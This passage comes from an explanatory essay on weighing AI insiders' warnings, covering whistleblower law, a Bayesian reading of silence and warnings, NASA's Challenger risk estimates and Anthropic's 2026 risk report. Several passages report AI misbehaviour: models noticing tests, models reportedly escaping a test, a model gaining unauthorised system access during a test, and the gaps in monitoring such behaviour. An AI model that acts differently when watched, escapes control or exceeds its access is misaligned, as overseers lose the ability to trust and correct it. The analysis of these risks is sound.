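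Audiences mostly saw these politicians as hypocrites. They thought less of them as leaders and were less willing to support them. Kreps told the University of Utah that leaders who take a moral stance "look inspiring and persuasive at first" but end up looking worse if they change their minds.

If technologists face the same reaction, it should be strongest against those who gave moral reasons for their work. An engineer who called a product safe because it passed a test can explain a change of mind by pointing to a later test that it failed, but this is harder for someone who joined an AI company because building AI carefully seemed right. The reaction could also silence people who have become less worried. A researcher who has told audiences that building AI is wrong may look just as hypocritical for deciding that it is fairly safe.

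But Fritz (2023), in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, objects that studies in which voters judge a politician from a short scenario leave out the details people normally use to tell a sincere change of mind from a hypocritical one. Technologists can often supply those details by explaining what they learned and when. Scientists may also be kinder to one another than voters are to politicians. Rohrer and colleagues report that public comment on their project was "overwhelmingly positive", and suggest that researchers may exaggerate the damage to their reputations. But fear of that damage can keep people quiet even if it is exaggerated.

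### OpenAI's exit agreements

Hinton wanted to leave Google partly so that he could stop censoring himself, which no contract had required him to do. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI also had a contract, which asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that anyone who refused to sign could lose their *vested equity*, the stake they had already earned. The agreement barred them from saying that it existed, so outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who said nothing was contented or had signed.

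*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign. OpenAI backed down after the press coverage and said it would not take back anyone's vested equity, but Kokotajlo couldn't have known that would happen when he refused.

In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws helped little because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, tolerate open criticism, and let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent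 organisation. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. By then the company had already backed away from its exit agreements, so these four presumably feared something else, such as losing their jobs or their colleagues' goodwill.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe how OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with it. She denies the discrimination. People who cannot tell which account is true may decide it is safer to say nothing.

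### Secret bombs and confidential models

Secrecy can silence even people who are willing to give up the money, as it did Rotblat when he left Los Alamos. In the United States, people can still go to prison for disclosing classified information without permission. The European Union's whistleblower directive does not override national laws on classified information.

AI companies keep their unreleased models confidential for commercial reasons and to protect them from theft. An employee who has seen such a model do something alarming can usually say "I am worried" in public, but not describe what the model did. The warning then sounds vague, and outsiders cannot check it, just as they cannot check the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. Even where the secrecy is justified, an employee with a confidential channel to a regulator can pass on the evidence without publishing it.

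### What the law protected in late 2026

Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report a breach of the law. That works well for fraud, but a company may be able to build something extremely dangerous without breaking any law.

California tried to deal with this in SB 53, which became law in September 2025 and applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The law (text on FindLaw) forbids these companies from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, even if the company has broken no law. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate.

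The danger must result from a catastrophic risk, which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control.

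An OpenAI engineer who had accurately predicted the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would not have met the threshold. The attack was the right kind of incident, a cyberattack by AI agents, but nothing suggests that it did anywhere near $1 billion of damage. To be protected, the engineer would have needed to be a covered employee with good reason to expect something far worse.

Employees who are not covered must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects only reports of illegal conduct. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that SB 53 helps them indirectly by making more conduct illegal. Large developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and must follow the safety frameworks they publish. An employee who reasonably believes the company is misleading the public about such a risk can therefore report it to the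 attorney general, though an employer's honest optimism would probably not count as misleading.

LawAI also lists several gaps in the law. The law does not cover contractors, who often test models for dangerous abilities, and does not explicitly protect people who go to the press or post on social media. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which a company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about every ten minutes. According to LawAI, as of January 2026 only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have trained a model large enough for the law to apply. Winshell (2025) argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards.

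The lawsuits employees can bring are probably a better deterrent than the fine. An employee has to show only that the protected report probably contributed to their dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. This rule makes it harder for a company to hide retaliation behind another reason. But it would help few people in the position of the executive OpenAI dismissed in January, because a child-safety problem is unlikely to meet the definition of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and tell their directors about the reports every quarter. LawAI warns that companies may be able to work out who sent a report, especially if only a few employees can use the channel.

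The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to an AI developer report violations of the EU's AI Act, anonymously if they wish. These people include employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026). The Commission's AI Office opened the tool in November 2025 and promises feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Protection against retaliation for reporting breaches of the act did not generally apply until 2 August 2026.

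The EU rules cover breaches rather than dangers, but they define a breach broadly. The wording, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 5 Definitions*, includes acts that "defeat the object or the purpose" of the rules and reasonable suspicions about breaches that are very likely to occur. According to the European Commission, the AI Act also requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. An engineer who foresaw the Hugging Face attack could therefore report that the company had not dealt with a serious risk, without predicting 50 casualties. It is less clear how much a European law could help an engineer dismissed in San Francisco.

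The United States had no federal law written for AI whistleblowers when Sayidali and colleagues reviewed proposals for one in August 2026. Federal employees can already report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but the laws for private companies mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025 with senators from both parties, would apply the same test to AI workers and also cover dangers to national security. A danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths to qualify. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, workers could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their boss, and those who suffered retaliation could win back their jobs and twice their lost pay.

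That bill was still in committee in June 2026, when Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the idea its best chance of a vote. The House has been slow to act on AI more generally. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

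| Law | Who it protects | Does a lawful but dangerous practice count? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for managing serious safety risks | Yes, if it could cause a catastrophe |
| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | No |
| EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers | Only if it defeats the purpose of the rules |
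| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | AI employees, and contractors in the defence-bill version | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |

New York is an exception among the states. LawAI notes that the state's general whistleblower law already covers contractors and protects people who report a significant danger to even one person.

These laws are designed for people with a specific danger to report to an authority. They do much less for someone who comes to think the whole project is a mistake and wants to say so in public, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic in September 2026. They also can't remove the most common reason for silence in the Loss-of-Confidence survey, which was not being sure enough.

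### What silence from staff is worth

Outsiders often take it as a good sign that a company's employees are not complaining, and how good a sign it is depends on how likely a worried employee would be to speak. Suppose that 30% of a company's staff privately doubt that its work is safe, and that nobody else claims to. If half of the doubters speak out, doubters make up about 18% of those who stay silent. If only 17% speak out, as in the Loss-of-Confidence survey, the share is about 26%, and if 1% do, it is just under 30%.

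half speak: 15 ÷ (15 + 70) ≈ 18%

17% speak: 24.9 ÷ (24.9 + 70) ≈ 26%

1% speak: 29.7 ÷ (29.7 + 70) ≈ 30%

One employee's silence is therefore weak evidence of confidence, even when speaking is fairly easy. The silence of an entire staff can be stronger evidence. If a company has 30 doubters and each has a 17% chance of speaking, the chance that all of them stay silent is about 0.4%. But if contracts and fear cut each person's chance of speaking to 1%, the chance that all 30 stay silent rises to about 74%.

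0.83³⁰ ≈ 0.004

0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

This calculation assumes that people decide independently, and they often don't. Coxon's resignation, for example, prompted Joe Benton to say more. If many employees are waiting for someone else to go first, a company's staff can say nothing for years and then several can give warnings within a month. Silence is therefore the weakest evidence that people haven't changed their minds when they are employees who have signed an agreement not to criticise the company, hold valuable shares in it and could not describe their evidence without revealing a secret. It is stronger evidence among retired researchers who are free to talk.

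## How much should a warning from someone who changed sides count?

Most employees say nothing in public against their company's work, whatever they privately think, so outsiders can learn little from their silence. A public warning is rarer and should count for more. How much more depends on how likely the person would be to give the same warning if the work were safe.

### Inside knowledge and personal cost

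Insiders' warnings deserve extra weight because insiders have seen things outsiders haven't, such as how an unreleased AI model behaves, and because they may lose money, friends or a career by speaking. A statement that harms the speaker, called a *statement against interest*, is harder to explain by self-interest. American courts usually exclude second-hand testimony, but they sometimes accept it if the original speaker was admitting something damaging, because people seldom do that unless they believe it. This is a reason to think the speaker is sincere, though a sincere speaker can still be mistaken.

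Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a company's work is dangerous. An employee of the company has a 20% chance of warning the public if the work is dangerous and a 5% chance if it is not, so a warning has a likelihood ratio of four.

after a warning: 1/9 × 0.20/0.05 = 4/9, or about 31%

If the employee says that all is well, the outsider's estimate hardly moves.

after reassurance: 1/9 × 0.80/0.95 ≈ 0.094, or about 8.6%

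Reassurance counts for so little because this employee would probably offer it in either case. If better legal protection tripled both chances of a warning, to 60% and 15%, a warning would count as much as before, but reassurance would lower the estimate to about 5%.

Other speakers have different chances of warning, and the next table gives some invented examples. Each row starts from the same 10% estimate.

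| Who gives the warning | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee with a lot to lose | 20% | 5% | 31% |
| A famous inventor who enjoys the attention | 40% | 20% | 18% |
| A chief executive whose product sounds more powerful as a result | 60% | 50% | 12% |
| A lifelong critic of the technology | 95% | 90% | 10.5% |

Listeners learn almost nothing new from hearing the lifelong critic repeat a warning they expected, though the critic may know more than anyone else in the table. They can learn much more from the critic's reasons and from whether the critic's earlier predictions came true.

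People who become less worried can also make statements against interest, as David Dalrymple did when he became optimistic about AI. Suppose a safety researcher has a 20% chance of publicly playing down the danger if it is small and a 5% chance if it is large. Hearing the researcher play it down should lower a reader's estimate of the probability that the danger is large from 10% to about 2.7%. An ordinary employee's reassurance would lower it much less.

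A change of mind also counts against the convert's judgement. Someone who admits to having been wrong for thirty years is asking people to trust the same judgement now. This is less worrying when the convert can explain what changed. Hinton, for example, could point to particular results that he had not expected.

### One alarm among a thousand employees

Large companies employ enough people that somebody is likely to raise a false alarm. If a company's work is safe, but each of its 1,000 employees has a 0.5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is dangerous and saying so in public, then on average five of them will do so.

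chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

On average there would be five. A reporter could write a moving and accurate profile of the most eloquent one, but readers would learn nothing about the danger from it, because there would almost certainly be someone like that to write about.

The share of employees who give a warning is more informative. Suppose each of 1,000 employees has a 2% chance of speaking out if the danger is real and a 0.5% chance if it is not. If they decide independently, eleven or more warnings are evidence of danger, and ten or fewer are evidence against it. Twenty warnings would be more than 300,000 times as likely if the danger were real than if it were not. That figure is not credible, because colleagues do not decide independently. If one resignation prompts the other nineteen, or all twenty people are reacting to the same alarming incident, twenty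 warnings may be little more informative than one.

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an open letter that more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI developers signed in July 2026, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a test. They asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. There were far too many signers to dismiss as a few people raising false alarms. But they included OpenAI's chief scientist and founders of Anthropic, so an ordinary employee risked little by signing. People can also want a way to slow AI development without thinking that disaster is likely.

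The number of people who hear a warning is even weaker evidence of whether it is true. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 about 1 million in two days. Leike had led a research team and made a similar complaint to Coxon's, so a difference in credibility is not enough to explain why Coxon's resignation drew sixteen times as many views.

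Lichtenberg attributes the difference mostly to timing, since Americans had turned against data centres during 2026 and were readier to hear bad news about AI. He also describes what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an *availability cascade*, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so more people repeat it. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones.

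### A convert on genetically modified crops

Whether audiences actually give converts extra weight is a separate question, and one experiment has tested it with a real convert. The British environmental writer Mark Lynas had campaigned against genetically modified (GM) crops. In 2013 he told a farming conference in Oxford that he had been wrong. Lyons, Hasell and colleagues, in *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, showed 727 American adults one of three video clips from his speech:

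- a 90-second argument for GM crops, for example that they need less insecticide
- an 83-second clip in which he listed what he used to believe and rejected each belief with the same arguments
- a clip of just over three minutes that added how he had changed his mind, after noticing that he defended climate science while ignoring the science on crops

The researchers expected that admitting a mistake might make a man seem more trustworthy or make his arguments seem stronger. Viewers of either conversion clip rated his arguments about 0.28 points higher on a seven-point scale than viewers of the plain argument did, but they did not find him significantly more credible. His long explanation worked no better than the short clip.

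The effect on people's views of GM crops was small. Lyons and colleagues estimated that the arguments seeming stronger raised support by 0.15 on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.75, or a fifth of a standard deviation. That estimate includes only the effect that came through perceived argument strength. The remaining estimated effects were slightly negative, so the totals were smaller.

short conversion clip: 0.146 (arguments) + 0.001 (credibility) − 0.063 (everything else) ≈ 0.08

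long conversion clip: 0.147 (arguments) + 0.006 (credibility) − 0.024 (everything else) ≈ 0.13

This analysis had roughly 200 people per clip, so chance could easily produce the first of these totals and might produce the second. Viewers also gave their opinion of GM crops before they rated the arguments, so people who already liked the crops may have rated the arguments generously.

The experiment was also a weak test of credibility, because 54% of the comparison group said, when asked, that the speaker had changed his mind. They had seen the plain argument, and nothing in that clip was meant to suggest a change of mind. Two experiments from the 1970s, which Lyons and colleagues cite, found that converts gained trust. In one of them, people rated a reformed alcoholic more favourably than a lifelong teetotaller as a speaker against drink.

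It is unclear how far any of this applies to warnings about AI. Lynas moved from alarm to reassurance, while Hinton moved the other way. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, where the researchers did the work, cautions that many participants had no strong opinion about GM crops to begin with. In *Re-Routing Persuasion*, Conlin, Kumble and colleagues later tested conversion messages on a more resistant audience, American adults who were not vaccinated against COVID-19. The messages improved attitudes to vaccination but did not directly reduce resistance to it.

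If audiences respond mainly to a convert's arguments, they are listening fairly sensibly. But Lynas made the same main arguments in all three clips, and people thought them stronger when he presented them as a change of mind. A reader can guard against this by asking whether the argument would be convincing from someone who had always believed it.

### Taking credit for a sin

After Hiroshima, Robert Oppenheimer said that "the physicists have known sin". The mathematician John von Neumann, who had also worked on the bomb, reportedly answered that people sometimes confess to a sin in order to take credit for it. The remark circulates in more than one wording, but the objection is that a scientist who admits to building something terrible is also claiming the achievement.

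Oppenheimer's own words give von Neumann some support. Time's *Science* quotes an article in which he described scientists' "troubled sense of responsibility" and wrote that the decisive physics "came straight out of our laboratories and our journals". The remark about laboratories and journals could also be read as a claim of credit. According to Physics Today's *Of Martians, aerodynamics, and fathering the bomb*, Oppenheimer often claimed not to want to be known as the father of the atomic bomb, but was also frequently proud of his part in it. An essay in The New York Review of Books argues that the poetic words he and his fellow bomb-builders borrowed expressed "awful pride".

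Pride and guilt can coexist, so even if von Neumann was right about Oppenheimer's vanity, the remorse may have been genuine. More importantly, the confession was about responsibility and made no claim about how likely a nuclear war was, so it was poor evidence about the danger whatever its motive. In 1949, Oppenheimer's committee had given reasons to think a hydrogen bomb would make the country less safe, and other people could check those reasons without knowing how he felt about himself.

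The objection applies to some AI researchers more than others. Hinton gets some credit whenever a newspaper calls him the godfather of AI, and he might enjoy that. But he also consoled himself that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't, which someone trying to claim credit would be unlikely to say. An unknown engineer who leaves after a few months has hardly any credit to claim. Where vanity plays a part, it makes a false alarm more likely and so weakens the warning, as in the second row of the table. The warning would be worthless only if the speaker were just as likely to give it when there was no danger.

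### Warnings as advertising

Some critics think that AI companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound impressive. An investor who hears that a model might one day overpower humanity may conclude that it can do routine work such as accounting. Coxon expected this criticism and wrote "This is not a marketing stunt" in his resignation post.

The objection applies most strongly to executives. They can describe the danger in general terms, promise to manage it better than their rivals and go on selling the product, so they may lose nothing by warning people. The likelihood ratio of such a warning is close to one, as in the table's third row. It rises if the executive also makes a real sacrifice, such as delaying a profitable model.

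But some of these people gave the same warnings before they had anything to sell. Sam Altman did so before he helped found OpenAI, and Evan Hubinger, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei all worked on the dangers of AI when there was almost no market for it. Advertising can't explain why they first held these beliefs, though it may affect how often their companies repeat them.

Warnings can also be bad for business, which would make them a risky form of marketing. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reports that Coxon's resignation was potentially complicating Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. The political reaction threatened the companies more directly. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a British MP had proposed banning "out-of-control" model development. Senator Bernie Sanders was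 already working on a bill to pause AI development.

### The critics who spoke first

The technology writer Maria Farrell raised a different objection in her 2020 essay *The Prodigal Techbro*. She compared people who had made money at companies such as Google and Facebook, and later became famous for denouncing them, to the prodigal son in the Bible. One of her examples was Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who campaigned against addictive apps. In the parable, the father holds a feast for the son who comes home after wasting his inheritance, but not for the brother who stayed and worked. Farrell likened that brother to activists who had criticised the industry for years on little pay, and whom nobody invited to speak once the public began to listen. She also thought this gave people an incentive to make money in the industry first and win praise for criticising it later.

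Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team, lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models. Google said she had resigned, and she said it had fired her. Meredith Whittaker, now president of the messaging service Signal, helped to organise a staff walkout at Google in 2018 and left the next year. After Hinton left Google, Whittaker criticised him in May 2023 for not supporting Gebru and others when they were taking risks much earlier in their careers. Hinton told CNN that their concerns were less existentially serious than his own.

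Whittaker's criticism bears on how much Hinton lost by giving his warning. He spoke out at 75, with his reputation secure and retirement near. Gebru was in mid-career and lost her position. If personal loss is a reason to believe someone, her warning deserved more weight than his on that ground, although his received far more attention.

Gebru and Whittaker were mostly concerned with harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination and surveillance, and with the power of the companies that built it. Hinton was warning that machines might take control from people. Gebru's courage is good evidence that she was sincere about the harms that concerned her, but it does not settle whether machines might take control. In 2023, she and her co-authors argued against the open letter calling for a pause, saying that talk of hypothetical disasters distracts people from real ones. That argument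 is about where attention should go, so someone could accept it and still think that Hinton might be right.

Farrell's objection is therefore mainly about fairness and incentives, but it also suggests a practical correction. A journalist or legislator who wants to know about a danger should look for people who described it before doing so was fashionable and check how their predictions turned out, since a recent convert has no such record.

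### Jacob Coxon's motives

People questioned Coxon's motives almost at once. Yann LeCun had already said that people in AI safety usually have an agenda, and Bolt (2026), in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, wrote on the conservative site Townhall that the story had become "a lot more complicated". ContentGrip, a marketing blog, points out in *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing* that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive on the same day as Coxon's statement. He had evidently planned the publicity. This shows that he wanted people to hear the warning, but he would have wanted that whether or not it was justified. Paul Berg likewise tied the timing of his unpublished 1978 letter on recombinant DNA to bills in Congress, and the evidence behind that letter was good.

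Money is a more serious question. Coxon addressed it the day after he resigned, in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He had worked there for four months, and employees had to stay for six before they owned any of their shares. The headline, which says that he "gave up his equity", slightly overstates the sacrifice. He gave up shares that he would have received by staying two more months, whereas Daniel Kokotajlo had risked nearly $2 million that he had already earned. Coxon's loss was still a real cost, and most people who wanted to profit from a stunt would have waited to receive the shares.

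Coxon also still owned shares in OpenAI. He had accused both OpenAI and its rival of acting irresponsibly, which makes it less likely that he was trying to help OpenAI by damaging the rival. His remaining shares would probably lose value if his warning led to strict regulation, but they might gain if it only made AI sound powerful. His finances therefore give no clear reason to doubt him.

His inside knowledge deserves closer attention than his motives. Axios called him a whistleblower, but he told the interviewer that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried that it would have to, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". That is a prediction about how companies behave under competition, and an outsider can judge it about as well as he can. But he also reported from experience that models knowing when they are being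 tested had become "a daily fact" of the work, and that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead. Shaya Zarkesh later described the same attitude to rivals.

Coxon's most widely spread claim, in the post that Axios quotes, was that the developers of AI sincerely think it could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Because the claim was about other people's beliefs, he was in a good position to know whether it was true, and his colleagues could contradict him if he was wrong. Several supported him instead. Joe Benton called his account "broadly accurate", and Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, agreed. According to Nolan, Marks added that more senior staff tended to be more concerned, which makes it harder to dismiss the warning as the nerves of a 27-year-old newcomer. Hubinger's support was a little weaker than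 it looked, because he put the chance of extinction above 10% "within the next decade", which runs to 2036, while Coxon's deadline was about 2030.

Coxon's resignation is therefore good evidence that serious people inside these companies fear a catastrophe, even if he enjoyed the attention, but it is much weaker evidence that they are right. ContentGrip advises companies facing a critic like him to "respond to the claim, not the person", and readers could do the same. They would then have to judge whether competition forces AI developers to take dangerous short cuts, which nobody can determine from Coxon's finances.

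## How should an AI developer's own risk assessment be read?

Readers can judge an employee's warning partly by what the employee gave up to make it. An organisation that assesses its own technology usually gives up nothing by being reassuring, and it wants to continue its work. NASA was in that position in the 1980s, and its case is useful because it gave its risk estimates as numbers and then flew the Space Shuttle for another 25 years.

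### The Space Shuttle's official failure rate

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Richard Feynman, who had worked on the atomic bomb, served on the commission that investigated the accident. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the very low ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

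NASA flew 135 shuttle missions before retiring the fleet in 2011 and lost two, Challenger and Columbia, or about 1 in 68. Two or more losses would have been quite likely if the engineers' estimate of the risk was right, and almost impossible if the managers' estimate was.

chance of at least two losses at 1 in 100: about 39%

chance of at least two losses at 1 in 100,000: about 1 in a million

The managers did not get their figure by counting failures. A safety officer had done that for earlier solid-fuel rockets, the type that lifted the shuttle off the ground, and found that 121 of nearly 2,900 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that careful inspection might bring it below 1 in 100 but not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew. Because the shuttle did, they wrote in 1985, "the probability of mission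 success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. The officials said they relied on engineering judgement instead of statistics, but their own engineers judged the shuttle to be far more dangerous than they did.

Estimates for the main engines show the same gap. NASA's engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center put the chance of an engine failure at 1 in 300, and the managers they reported to put it at 1 in 100,000. But engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, put it at 1 in 10,000, so technical knowledge did not keep them from being optimistic about their own product.

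NASA also treated near-failures as reassurance. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the booster rockets, and on some flights hot gas had eroded them, which the designers had not expected. On one flight the erosion went a third as deep as the cut that had made a ring fail in a test. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The bridge is still standing, but its design has failed and it has no safety factor. The 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's last had all returned safely, but that would happen 79% of the time even if each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of disaster.

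NASA also loosened its rules. It had originally allowed an engine to run for only half as long as two test engines had run without failing. Then cracks appeared in the turbine blades of a fuel pump, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA made that the limit for those blades. It also stopped counting cracks as failures and counted only broken blades, a definition by which no engine had ever failed. Feynman thought this happened because engineers could not keep up with the launch schedule, and so "the criteria are altered so that flights may still be certified in time".

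He had no such complaint about the shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested it as if it were a hostile customer, and everyone took an error found at that stage very seriously. The same agency could therefore assess itself well when it gave some of its staff the job of finding faults.

Feynman suggested that the managers may have exaggerated their figure to secure funding, or may have believed it because they hardly communicated with their engineers. The second explanation would be an example of MacKenzie's certainty trough.

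### Anthropic's risk report of August 2026

AI developers have begun to publish *risk reports*, which assess the dangers of their own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first attempt, a trial run. It concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible".

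Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models that existed on 15 July, including Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable system, Model 2, that the company used only internally. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk (the risk that models pursue goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", although it said the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

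Anthropic's argument for "low" has eight parts. Most of them concern means, motive and opportunity, terms METR used in an earlier study of four AI companies, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. On means, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use undetected. On motive, it argues that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm and that severe, hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. On opportunity, it argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop most of the harm a misaligned model might attempt. It also argues that it has considered the right threats and that the risk of someone deliberately building a misaligned model is low.

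Anthropic bases its claim about hidden misalignment on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, a review of how the current models were trained, and tests of their behaviour. It says that each makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and concludes from all four that it is "very unlikely". Whether that follows depends on how independent the four kinds of evidence are. If a reader starts by thinking there is a 20% chance of hidden misalignment, and each kind of evidence halves the odds, the chance falls to about 1.5% if the four are independent, but only to about 11% if they all reflect the same information.

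four independent kinds of evidence: 1/4 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/64, or about 1.5%

four that share one weakness and so count as one: 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, or about 11%

A developer's risk assessment could miss a model that behaves well only when it knows people are testing it. Such a model could pass the behaviour tests, and similar models could have made the company's past experience look better than it was. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its report.

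Some of what Anthropic disclosed also weakens its case. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists the admissions. Anthropic had exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training, which could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. It had directly trained on misaligned behaviour in one production run, and it had once left agents that had access to sensitive resources unmonitored and unrestricted. These admissions are a reason to trust Anthropic's honesty, because a company trying only to reassure people would have left them out, but they are also a reason to doubt its control over its models.

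### Why METR agreed

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to alignment training and safeguards.

The reason for a low rating affects how long it will last. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is the chance that the models are able to cause one, times the chance that they are inclined to, times the chance that the safeguards fail. Using invented numbers, one reader trusts training and safeguards, and another relies mostly on the models' limited ability:

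trusts training and safeguards: 10% × 10% × 20% = 0.2%

relies on limited ability: 1% × 40% × 50% = 0.2%

They agree completely about today's models. If the next generation has a 50% chance of being capable enough, they no longer do:

trusts training and safeguards: 50% × 10% × 20% = 1%

relies on limited ability: 50% × 40% × 50% = 10%

So METR's agreement provides little evidence about the models that came after July. Two months after that date, Amodei warned that within a year a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet.

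Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A rating that would probably be the same whether the risk was high or low has a likelihood ratio close to one, and should hardly change anyone's estimate.

Two discoveries in 2026 support that criticism. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on computer security, says that Anthropic had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that help to prevent misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. When Anthropic found out, it changed an earlier rating to a worse one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) discloses that an early version of one of the company's models gained unauthorised access to a real computer system during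 a test in January 2026. Anthropic did not know this when it rated misalignment risk "very low" the following month, and found out in August.

METR read the internal version of Anthropic's risk report, which contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A developer may have a good reason to keep such examples secret, since describing what a monitor misses would help anyone trying to evade it. But if a company publishes the strengths of its defences and withholds the weaknesses for security reasons, the public version will be too reassuring even if every sentence in it is true.

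The reviewers had only Anthropic's report and called their own review "relatively lightweight", so their agreement is less informative than a second opinion based on separate evidence. Their criticisms deserve more weight than their agreement because they were based on the company's own case for itself.

### The prospectus and the staff

Anthropic also described its risks to investors, in a prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the prospectus "repeats a lot". American law requires a prospectus to describe the main factors that make an investment risky, and investors can sue if the company leaves out something important. Lawyers therefore have a reason to list every danger they can think of, and much less reason to estimate how likely each one is.

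The harm is also different, because a prospectus covers losses to shareholders. A strict safety law would count as a risk to investors even if it made everyone safer.

The company's employees have given personal estimates as well, such as Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% for the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. These are the three side by side:

| Assessment | Harm | Period or models covered | Audience |
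|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk report | A catastrophe caused by its own models | Models that existed on 15 July 2026 | The public and outside reviewers |
| Share prospectus | Anything that could seriously hurt investors | As long as someone might hold the shares | Investors and regulators |
| Hubinger's estimate | AI from any developer kills everyone | The next decade | Colleagues and the public |

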